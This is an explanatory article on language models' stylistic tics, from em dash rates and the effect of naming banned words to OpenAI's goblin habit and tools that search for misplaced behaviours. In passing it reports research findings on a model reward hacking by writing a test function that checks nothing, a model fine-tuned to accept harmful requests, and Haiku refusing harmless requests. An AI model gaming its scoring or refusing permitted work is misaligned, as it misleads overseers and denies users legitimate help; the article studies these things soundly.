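For comparison, Freeburg counted the em dashes in eight published essays by human writers, totaling 57,232 words. The average was 3.23 per 1,000 words, with individual essays ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's rate is about three times the average of this small sample but lower than that of one of the essays, so the rate in a single text is weak evidence of whether a machine wrote it.

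Freeburg then ran four of the models under a third condition, which kept the ban on markdown and added the sentence "Do not use em dashes."

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid markdown | Also told to avoid em dashes | Share of dashes left under both bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | none |
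| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | none |

The explicit ban on em dashes lowered the rate in every model, but GPT-4.1 kept about a third of its dashes and DeepSeek V3 nearly a fifth. These models differ from Claude mostly in how strongly the instructions affect them. Because dashes are rare relative to words, the fall in their log-odds is close to the natural logarithm of the original rate divided by the new one. The bans on markdown and em dashes together lowered the log-odds by about 1.1 in GPT-4.1 and about 1.7 in DeepSeek V3. The markdown ban alone lowered them by 3.8 in Claude Opus 4.6, which originally used dashes nearly as often as DeepSeek V3.

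Freeburg put the instructions in the user's message and used no system prompt, so the figures don't directly measure what a developer's prompt or a ChatGPT user's custom instructions would achieve. Models may follow a system prompt less reliably than a user's message, as Mu and colleagues found. Freeburg also didn't test the ban on em dashes by itself.

The samples are also small. A rate of 0.15 amounts to one or two dashes in 10,000 words. Both experiments include the first two conditions, and comparing the results gives an idea of the noise. DeepSeek's default rate was 6.95 in one and 8.66 in the other, and GPT-5.4's was 1.43 and then 0.75. Even after 10,000 words without a dash, a model's true rate could be as high as 0.3 per 1,000 words, because a model with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of producing none. At that rate, about one 500-word answer in seven would contain a dash.

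### How small rates add up

A person who bans em dashes usually wants none at all, and will judge an answer by whether it contains one. If dashes fall independently at an average rate of r per 1,000 words, the chance that a text of L thousand words contains none is

P(none) = exp(−rL)

When explicitly told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 still uses 3.86 per 1,000 words, about a third as many as without the instruction. A 500-word answer therefore contains 1.93 on average. If the dashes follow a Poisson distribution, about 15 per cent of 500-word answers contain none, and roughly 85 per cent break the instruction.

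| Model and instruction | 200 words | 500 words | 2,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no instruction | 10% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| GPT-4.1, told to avoid em dashes | 46% | 15% | 0.04% |
| DeepSeek V3, told to avoid em dashes | 73% | 46% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told only to avoid markdown | 96% | 91% | 68% |

The percentages are the chances that a text of each length contains no em dash.

This arithmetic may explain some of the anger on the forum. A user who compares a 500-word answer from before adding the instruction with one from after will most likely find dashes in both and conclude that ChatGPT ignored the request. A short first reply may well have no dashes, but ten replies of 200 words add up to 2,000 words, so dashes will almost certainly return within a few drafts, even if the instruction remains just as effective throughout.

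In real prose, em dashes don't occur independently of each other. Writers often use them in pairs around an aside, and one dash in a text can make another more likely. At the same average rate, this clustering leaves more answers without any dashes. If all of GPT-4.1's dashes came in pairs, there would be 1.93 pairs per 1,000 words, and 38 per cent of 500-word answers would contain no dashes, though most would still contain some.

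Freeburg also ran a smaller test with longer essays, giving four models three topics each and a target of 5,000 words. GPT-4.1 used 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words without instructions and 6.97 under the explicit ban, or about 65 dashes in the 9,331 words it wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 12.91 to zero. Freeburg's explanation is that longer texts need more transitions, but they may not need more per 1,000 words. It could also be that the instruction is further away by the end of a long essay, or that each dash already written gives the model an example to continue. Three topics are too few to tell which explanation is right.

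To keep 99 per cent of 500-word answers free of em dashes, a model could use only about 0.02 per 1,000 words, or one in 50,000 words. GPT-4.1 under the explicit ban would still have to reduce its rate by a factor of about 190.

### Why models favour the em dash

Any explanation has to account for large differences between models. In *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, Chambers gave five short writing tasks to 27 models available through Amazon's cloud service. All eight of Meta's Llama models used no em dashes. Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, used 21.7 per 1,000 words, while its predecessor, Palmyra X4, used none. Each model wrote only about 500 words, so small a sample could mislead, but Freeburg also found no em dashes in about 40,000 words from two Llama models.

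Freeburg attributes language models' habit of using em dashes to markdown. Models learn from a great deal of markdown text, including software documentation and answers on programming sites, where hyphens open list items and rows of hyphens separate sections. The em dash is not part of markdown, but it can similarly mark a boundary inside an ordinary sentence. Freeburg argues that when an instruction removes headers and bullets, models keep marking boundaries with the em dash because it is the only one of these marks that still counts as prose.

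The fact that em dashes survive a ban on markdown only weakly supports this theory, because a ban on headers and bullets wouldn't be expected to remove ordinary punctuation. Freeburg writes that semicolons show no comparable resistance, but gives no counts of them. Claude's results fit a link with markdown better. An instruction that never mentioned em dashes removed nearly all of them, as expected if Claude had learned to treat them as formatting. But the same instruction asked for "flowing prose", which could also have discouraged dashes.

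Freeburg tried to detect the tendency before post-training by comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version, which had only learned to predict text, produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the assistant version produced none in 9,241. Four dashes are very few, and ordinary imitation of human writing would explain them, since the rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words is far below the human average. Freeburg also concedes that the theory is hard to refute, because post-training can be said to have amplified the tendency in any model that uses many dashes and suppressed it in any model that uses none.

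Another possible explanation is that the models picked up the habit from older printed books. Goedecke notes in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that GPT-3.5 did not have the habit, while GPT-4o used roughly ten times as many dashes. Between the two models, AI companies began scanning printed books for training data. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. If the scanned books were older than the pirated ones the companies already had, they would have contained more dashes. Goedecke cites a study of English punctuation which found that dash use peaked at about 0.35 per cent of words in 1860, compared with 0.25 to 0.275 per cent in recent decades.

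Those percentages are too close together to explain the habit. A model that copied the prose of 1860 perfectly would use about 3.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, but GPT-4.1 uses three times as many. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation. He also raises a good objection to it, which is that if models learned their punctuation from old books, it is odd that the rest of their prose doesn't read like *Moby-Dick*.

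Models may use so many em dashes because the people who judge their answers like them, in the same way that reward models learned to favour lists. Altman said that OpenAI added em dashes because users liked them, which is the only first-hand evidence about a cause, but he didn't explain how the company added them. This account also fits the sudden change between Palmyra X4 and X5 and the absence of em dashes in Llama, since each company trains on different judgements. The evidence is against a more specific theory. Some people have suggested that the dashes came from African English, as the word "delve" may have done, because OpenAI hired many raters in Africa. But Goedecke found em dashes at only 0.022 per cent of words in a collection of Nigerian English, less than a tenth of the usual rate.

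Post-training therefore seems to determine how often a model uses the em dash, however the model first learned to use it. It is unclear why judges would have liked the em dash in particular. Goedecke suggests that it makes prose sound conversational, and Chambers suggests that it looks polished.

### Newer models

Companies have since reduced em dash use in the models themselves. The marketing agency Graphite compared 10,000 articles by human writers with 90,000 by nine models on the same topics. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88 per cent less often than people did before ChatGPT, while Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as people. Graphite later added Claude Opus 5.5, which used 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with 2.92 for Opus 5 (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*).

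Graphite did not ask the models to avoid em dashes. Opus 5.5 used 0.015 per 1,000 words, a rate at which more than 99 per cent of 500-word articles would contain none. By default, it therefore avoids them far better than GPT-4.1 did under an explicit ban. The improvement presumably came from training. Druck told Franzen he suspects that companies test for well-known habits and try to remove them, but Graphite's counts can't confirm this.

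The rate depends heavily on what the model is writing. Both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 used many more dashes in chat than in Graphite's articles. *AI 写作特征减少* (杨, 2026) reports that Arena, a site where users compare models, found 15.2 dashes per 1,000 words for Opus 5 and 0.8 for Opus 5.5 in chat answers from August and September 2026. At the lower rate, about a third of 500-word answers would still contain at least one dash.

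In a smaller study, *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from*, Keleher asked 17 models for social media and blog posts on topics likely to attract em dashes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 26 in fifteen posts. Keleher's *Em dash investigation code* calculates dashes per character. Assuming six characters per word, GPT-5.5 used about 4 per 1,000 words, compared with 11 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5's rate is well above Freeburg's figures for the earlier GPT-5.4, although the difference in tasks may account for it.

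All these counts measure defaults, so they don't show how well the newer models obey a ban. They do show that a model can replace em dashes with similar punctuation, which a count of em dashes alone would miss. Llama 4 Maverick used no em dashes in Chambers's test, but Keleher found 13 of the shorter en dashes, set between spaces and used the same way. In *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, the programmer lalitm describes switching from a Fable model to Opus 5 mid-session. Fable had put 11 em dashes in code comments, while Opus 5 put in none but used 36 double hyphens. Opus 5 still used em dashes in chat.

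Other tics change from model to model. Graphite looked for words, phrases and sentence patterns that a model uses at least twice as often as people do, and found 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which suggests that Anthropic was responding to a real habit when it banned "genuinely" in the Opus 5 prompt. Opus 5.5 used "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5.

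### Does naming a forbidden thing make it more likely?

An instruction to avoid em dashes has to mention them, so some developers worry that a ban will backfire. The experiments suggest that bans can backfire, but that banning words a model is already likely to use usually does more good than harm.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied the question in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using 2,500 questions, such as what the capital of France is, that each have one obvious one-word answer. Rana measured the probability of that word with and without an instruction not to use it, then sampled 16 answers to each question with the instruction in place. The figures below come from a revised version of the paper, for which Rana corrected several errors and reran every experiment.

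The ban failed more often when the word was more likely to begin with. Where its original probability was below 0.2, it appeared in 5 per cent of answers despite the ban. Where the probability was 0.8 or higher, it appeared in 44 per cent. Rana summarises the trend as

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

where P₀ is the probability of the word without the ban. The formula describes averages well but predicts individual questions poorly.

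Rana counted a question as a failure if the model's single most probable answer under the ban contained the word. In 27 per cent of the 624 failures, the ban had raised the word's probability. In another 40 per cent it had lowered the probability substantially but not enough to prevent the failure, and in the remaining third it had made little difference. The ban also raised the probability in 13 per cent of the successes, but not enough to make the word part of the most probable answer. Across both groups, naming the word made it more likely in about one question in six.

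The ban's average effect depended on how likely the model was to write the word without it. Words with a probability of at least 0.8 still appeared 44 per cent of the time under the ban, which was a large reduction. Words with a probability below 0.2 left little room for improvement, and the ban had almost no effect on them on average. It lowered the probability by about 0.02 in 942 questions but raised it by about 0.41 in the other 62.

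Rana's task is harsher than a ban on punctuation, because the forbidden word was the right answer and the model had no good replacement. The game of Taboo is closer to ordinary writing, because players must describe a word without using the most obvious related words but can choose other ways to describe it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play with 194 Italian cards. Google's Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words on 34.0 per cent of the cards when it hadn't seen them, and on 91.2 per cent when the prompt listed them and told the model to avoid them.

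OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 24.7 to 72.2 per cent without hidden reasoning, and reached 97.4 per cent with it. Its few remaining lapses with reasoning were all different words that shared a root with a forbidden one. Candussio and colleagues also had models guess the target words from the descriptions. The models guessed about as well as before, so the instruction did not obviously make the descriptions worse, though they guessed poorly throughout.

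*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that bans backfire. Its title refers to a psychological experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear thought of it more. The researchers gave nine open models prompts that contained "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of X at the end. In most of the models, X was much more likely right after the instruction than after a lot of other text. GPT-OSS-20B, the newest OpenAI model tested, showed little or none of this effect.

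The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ban, because both prompts contain it. The main measure shows that a recently mentioned word is more likely than one mentioned long ago, which would probably also be true after "please mention X". Mann and colleagues also measured probabilities without having the models write answers, and several of the nine models, such as GPT-2 Small, had no training in following instructions. The result is good evidence that mentioning a word affects its later probability, but it is poor evidence that a current assistant would do better without the ban.

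In Freeburg's third condition, the instruction named the em dash. All four models had a lower rate than when the instruction banned only markdown, although for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the difference was one or two dashes. Naming it cut GPT-4.1's rate by more than half and DeepSeek V3's by two thirds. Both models used em dashes heavily, and Rana's results also favour a ban for such models. Opus 5.5 hardly uses em dashes in articles, so developers gain almost nothing by keeping an old ban in a prompt for writing articles, and should check that it doesn't bring a few of them back.

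## Goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. They might call a bug in a program a "little goblin", for example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a particular reward in its training, whereas outsiders can only guess why ChatGPT came to favour the em dash. The models picked up the habit while training under a system prompt for a "Nerdy" ChatGPT personality, and OpenAI later used a different system prompt to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool.

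### How OpenAI found the cause

OpenAI first looked into its models' use of "goblin" in November 2025, soon after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare. The company did not find the increase especially alarming.

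A bigger increase came with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personalities. These are styles that users can select, each with its own system prompt. The Nerdy prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published do not mention goblins or any other creature.

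Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5 per cent of responses therefore contained 33.3 per cent of the mentions, and the ratio between the two rates is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

An average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT. Some of that gap could come from the prompt's instruction to be playful, or from the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. The growth from one model to the next is more informative, because neither the prompt nor the users are likely to have changed much in a few months. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the figures from OpenAI's chart.

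| Personality | Change in goblin mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

These multiples allow a rough estimate of the gap under GPT-5.2. If the factor of 78 describes GPT-5.4, and goblin use in the rest of ChatGPT grew about as much as it did under the Default personality, then Nerdy responses in GPT-5.2 had only about three times as many goblins as other responses (78 × 1.64 / 39.8). On that estimate, the prompt's wording explains at most a small part of the gap in GPT-5.4, and most of it came from how later training taught the model to respond to the prompt.

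OpenAI then used Codex to search its training records for the cause. Codex compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, but a small difference could have been enough. If the penalty strength β were 0.1, as in the earlier invented example of reinforcement learning, a score advantage of only 0.37 would multiply a habit's odds by about 40.

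The audit also doesn't show whether the reward favoured goblins themselves. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and may have scored higher for that reason. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem for lists by comparing answers that differed only in their formatting, but OpenAI reports no such test for creatures. The distinction matters less for the trained model, because reinforcement learning makes every token of a high-scoring answer more likely, including tokens that didn't raise the score.

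### How the habit spread beyond the prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also became more common in answers written without that prompt. To find out whether the reward had caused this, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

A model uses the same weights whatever its prompt, so a training update that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt also makes it more likely after any other prompt the model processes similarly. The reward scores only answers written under the Nerdy prompt, so it does not counteract this. If the update adds the same amount to the word's log-odds everywhere, a rare word becomes more frequent by about the same factor everywhere. Adding 1, for example, makes it about 2.7 times as common, whether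 it started in one answer in a hundred or one in ten thousand. OpenAI's observation during training fits this pattern.

The figures from actual use fit poorly with a fully shared shift, which would have multiplied mentions of goblins in the Default personality by about 40 as well. The real multiple was 1.6. Later stages of training may have pushed the default back down, or the samples that OpenAI tracked may have differed from ordinary chats. By the time the habit reached users, it was strongest in the livelier personalities and had not grown in the businesslike ones, so the prompt still mattered a good deal.

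OpenAI describes a second route, which runs through the training data:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns to imitate them, and uses the word still more.

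The effect of step 4 depends largely on whether the developers keep the system prompt with each reused example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that goblins appear in 10 per cent of Nerdy answers and 0.1 per cent of all others, and that 5 per cent of the reused examples come from Nerdy. If each example keeps its original prompt, the model can learn to associate goblins with the Nerdy prompt. If the developers drop the prompts, the model trains on a mixture in which about 0.6 per cent of answers contain a goblin (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.1), and it learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers about six times as often as before. The next model then starts from that higher rate and writes examples of its own. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it kept the prompts.

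The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence for the direct route. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", which it also classed as tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The company did not publish how many of these examples a model had written, or how GPT-5.5 would have behaved without them. But GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had produced it.

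### A controlled version with small models

OpenAI's account describes a single case, without controlled experiments. Inspired by that case, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They generated answers to thousands of ordinary requests, using a prompt that combined the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt with an instruction to mention a goblin every time. They then fine-tuned separate copies of each model on these answers, each with a different system prompt, and counted goblin mentions in the copies' answers to new requests, both under the system prompt used in training and under others.

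| Prompt during goblin training | Goblins under that prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Llama 3.1 8B) | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| A more distinctive prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| The same, after earlier goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The last two rows are averages over three prompts. The habit spread widely when the models learned it under a bland prompt but hardly at all under a distinctive one. In models trained with the Nerdy sentence, goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common with the sentence than without it, which places it among the distinctive prompts.

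This seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, since a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed there, but the bottom row suggests how it could have spread. Goblin training without any system prompt produced goblins in 46.4 per cent of answers under other prompts. A further round under a distinctive prompt raised that to 68.0 per cent, although the same round had almost no effect on other prompts in a model with no earlier goblin training. Once a model has some of a habit by default, rewarding the habit under one prompt can strengthen it under all of them. OpenAI's loop could have created that default by putting goblins into general training data, and OpenAI allows that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

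The comparison is limited because the small models imitated examples that all contained a goblin, while OpenAI's much larger models learned from a reward that only tended to favour creatures. Zhao and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning for goblins, and it may spread habits more readily than imitation does.

Zhao and colleagues' general explanation is that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when nobody asks for anything else, which also influences its answers under other prompts. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to this persona changes the persona too, so the trained habit can spread to other prompts. To measure closeness, they averaged the model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and compared the result with the average under no added prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four kinds of habit, habits tended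 to spread less when the training prompt was further from the default before training, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues suggest using this distance to judge which of two prompts will contain a habit better, but do not claim that it predicts how far a given habit will spread.

They also tested where in the input the habit takes effect by running a fine-tuned model and replacing its internal activity at chosen tokens with the original model's. In models whose goblin habit stayed confined to one system prompt, replacing the activity at that prompt removed many of the goblins. In the model trained as a "helpful assistant", the important tokens were instead the markers that open the assistant's turn. The chat template puts those markers into every conversation, which would explain why a habit attached to them appears under any system prompt.

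### The repairs and what each could reach

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which took effect at once and needed no training. If people who had used it then got goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have dropped by about 66 per cent, and OpenAI's chart shows a sharp fall for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But the change did not affect the remaining third of mentions, which came from responses that had never used the Nerdy prompt.

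OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Both measures could change a model's weights, but only in later training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

A word filter strict enough to catch every tic also removes sensible uses, as with the frogs, and may still leave traces of the habit. In *subliminal learning*, a model that trains on another model's answers picks up a trait even from answers that don't display it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 14 quirks, such as flattery, in which student models learned from the answers of a teacher model that had the quirk. Removing every example that openly showed the quirk did not make the students any less likely to confess to it. A confession is only indirect evidence of behaviour,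 and a habit of using particular words may be easier to filter out than flattery. Still, a model trained on a goblin-prone model's answers might pick up the habit even if the word "goblin" has been deleted from them.

OpenAI's employees noticed that GPT-5.5 tended to bring up goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so the company added a sentence to the developer prompt telling the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The six named creatures are the ones that OpenAI lists as tics, with the frog left out. The sentence appears twice in instructions more than 3,500 words long, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

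The instruction could take effect immediately in every GPT-5.5 session in Codex, but not when people used the model through other software, because that software supplies its own prompt. For users who wanted the model to mention goblins again, OpenAI published a command that deletes every line containing the word "goblins" from the instructions and then starts Codex.

The instruction is broader than the problem because it covers all animals, and only its exception for relevance lets the model discuss them with someone writing software for a zoo. It also doesn't address the tendency to use whimsical metaphors that produced the goblins, so a model that followed it perfectly could still compare a bug to a haunted house.

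### What happened after the instruction

OpenAI did not publish how often Codex mentioned goblins with and without the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown. The comparison would be easy to make, because the command for removing the instruction leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The available evidence is a handful of posts by users, mostly about a different product.

The best-documented user is Barron Roth, a product manager at Google. He counted more than 20 unprompted mentions of goblins, including one in which the model called a flaw in his code a "classic little goblin", according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* describes what seems to be a search of his chat logs, in which one assistant used the word several times in one day. But Roth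 was running GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a tool that lets a model operate a computer and adds many instructions of its own. Unless OpenClaw also included Codex's sentence banning goblins, the model was working without the ban. Nik Pash, who works on Codex, replied that behaviour like this was "one of the reasons" for the instruction.

One report, PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, mentions a user quoted by WIRED whose model kept talking about gremlins and goblins after the update meant to stop it. The closest match in the WIRED article, *OpenAI Really Wants Codex to Shut Up About Goblins*, is a user who wrote that the model "can't stop speaking of bugs" as gremlins and goblins. The quoted post doesn't mention an update, and the article introduces it as one of several about OpenClaw, so PC Gamer may have read too much into it.

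Experiments by Zhao and colleagues on other habits give some idea of how much a system prompt can counteract training, and the results vary widely. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request when it had no system prompt. Adding a prompt that told it to refuse such requests cut acceptance to 26.2 per cent, compared with zero for the original model.

In another test, the prompt had no clear effect. Qwen3-4B learned through reinforcement learning to solve programming problems, but the scoring had a loophole. The model could define its own test function, and a function that tested nothing scored as well as a correct solution. After training, the model cheated this way in 49.8 per cent of its answers under the training prompt. It cheated in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that told it to solve problems normally and avoid "reward hacking", the usual term for exploiting a flaw in the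 scoring. The difference is within the variation between training runs. However, that prompt did not describe the loophole, and a small model may not have connected the term with what it was doing. The Codex sentence names the unwanted words, so it probably worked better, though its repetition suggests that OpenAI was not confident that stating it once would be enough.

OpenAI's account stops at GPT-5.5, so it is unclear whether newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, still have the habit or the instruction. Removing the reward and filtering the data should have reduced the habit in later models. Codex users can look for the instruction in the model instructions file that OpenAI's command reads, but finding it there would not prove that the model still has the habit.

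### Was the instruction a reasonable stopgap?

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI had few alternatives. Retraining a model that was about to launch would have been an expensive way to fix what was mostly a nuisance, while the system prompt instruction took minutes to write and users could remove it. OpenAI was also repairing the training, so it was not relying on the prompt as a permanent solution. Companies have used prompt changes as emergency repairs for much more serious faults.

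PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid" and asked whether the root cause remained. It did remain in GPT-5.5, because the model's weights still made it likely to mention goblins when the instruction was missing. The criticism is less fair for later models, since OpenAI had found and removed the reward responsible.

The reward for creatures may have been only one instance of a broader problem. OpenAI had trained a style under one prompt without knowing how far it would spread, and several months passed between the first signs and the explanation. It found the cause partly by luck, because "goblin" is a strange word that a program can count and a researcher happened to ask about it. A slight increase in flattery or overconfidence could spread in the same way and would be much harder to notice. Suppressing the symptom with a prompt could make matters worse by preventing the kind of complaints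 from users and employees that led OpenAI to investigate.

In this case the instruction drew attention to the fault, because OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a 28 April post by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI. He reasoned that system prompts are usually as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the line. OpenAI explained the fault the next day. If the same sentence had been in a private prompt, outsiders might never have learned of the problem.

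The stopgap was therefore sensible, but neither it nor removing one reward would prevent the next habit from spreading beyond the prompt it was trained under. Zhao and colleagues tested a training method that might. While the model learns a behaviour under one prompt, the method penalises it for drifting from its original answers under the default prompt. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under a "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent and left it at 61.0 per cent under the training prompt. In the programming test, the penalty reduced cheating to 0.2 per cent or less under all four prompts tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

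This method would appeal to a company in OpenAI's position mainly because developers would not need to know in advance which habit to look for. But it assumes that the original model is worth preserving. If that model already mentioned goblins by default, as GPT-5.1 may have done, the same penalty would help to preserve the habit.

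## Habits triggered by the wording of a question

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from autumn 2025, replied that 5+8=13 is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. This habit depends on how the user words the question, whereas OpenAI's goblins were most common under one system prompt. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Haiku about sixty versions of a similar question, 20 times each, and counted how often it answered no.

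| Question | Share of "no" answers |
|---|---|
| 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is the statement 2+5=7 true? | 90% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |

Haiku accepted the sum every time after "Is it true that" and rejected it every time after "Is it correct that", so the arithmetic can't be the difficulty. Murray and colleagues found no clear grammatical or formatting pattern in the results. Haiku also rejected most other small sums in the plain form, except when the first number equaled the second or was twice as large. The contradiction within the answer probably arises because the model writes its first word before it has written out the sum. If the wording makes "No" very likely, the rest of the answer has to continue from that wrong first word.

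Murray and colleagues trace such failures to the way companies assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting false claims. The questions in a chunk often resemble each other in ways that nobody intended, and the model can learn to treat the resemblance as a cue for the behaviour. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training. The behaviour is usually desirable, since an assistant should sometimes contradict its user, but the training data rarely includes examples of when not to use it. *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, a 2025 paper, describes a related habit in which models associate sentence structures with subject areas.

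Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's training data, so outsiders can't tell which part of it led to Haiku's sums. In the instructions for their automated judge, Murray and colleagues say they suspect too much training against hallucinations and conspiracy theories.

### Searching for misplaced behaviour

To find such habits before users do, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). It needs a written description of the failure to look for and a large stock of attributes, which are short descriptions of questions such as "The query is in Russian". The search then runs in rounds:

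1. SURF draws up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a question that has all of them. A typical round produces 360 questions.
2. The model under test answers, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring questions from all rounds so far.
4. Each attribute receives a weight equal to the total score of the kept questions that have it. An attribute found in two kept questions with scores of 90 and 80 gets a weight of 170, and SURF draws it more often in the next round.

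The tool needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. It found that GPT-5.1 wrote Python code in reply to a list of everyday plans, such as going for a walk if it's sunny, and that Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about accidentally locking a son in his room as an amusing riddle.

The search found far more failures in some models than in others. Of the 75 questions that each search produced, 52 per cent led Haiku 4.5 to contradict the user wrongly, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.5. For refusals of harmless requests, the rates were 100 per cent for Haiku 4.5 and 1 per cent for Opus 4.5. The search was designed to find failures, so these rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter them.

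To test whether the failures recurred, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 questions from a search, reworded each in 20 ways, and sampled 100 answers to each version. Average failure rates were mostly in the tens of per cent, and rewording lowered them only slightly, although a few rewordings eliminated Haiku's habit completely.

### Tracing a habit to its training data

Finding the cause requires access to the training data, so Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model whose training data has all been released by its developer, the research institute Ai2. Their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), works backwards from a bad answer. A language model first writes ten descriptions of every training question and ten of every training answer, and software sorts the question descriptions into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. TURF then identifies what was wrong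 with the bad answer, finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data, and counts the kinds of question those answers were paired with. The suspected trigger is the feature of the user's question with the highest count.

SURF had found that Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code when a question used formal vocabulary. For the feature "extensive code examples", TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 closest matches came from questions in highly formal and elaborate language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85 per cent of them in a single coding dataset.

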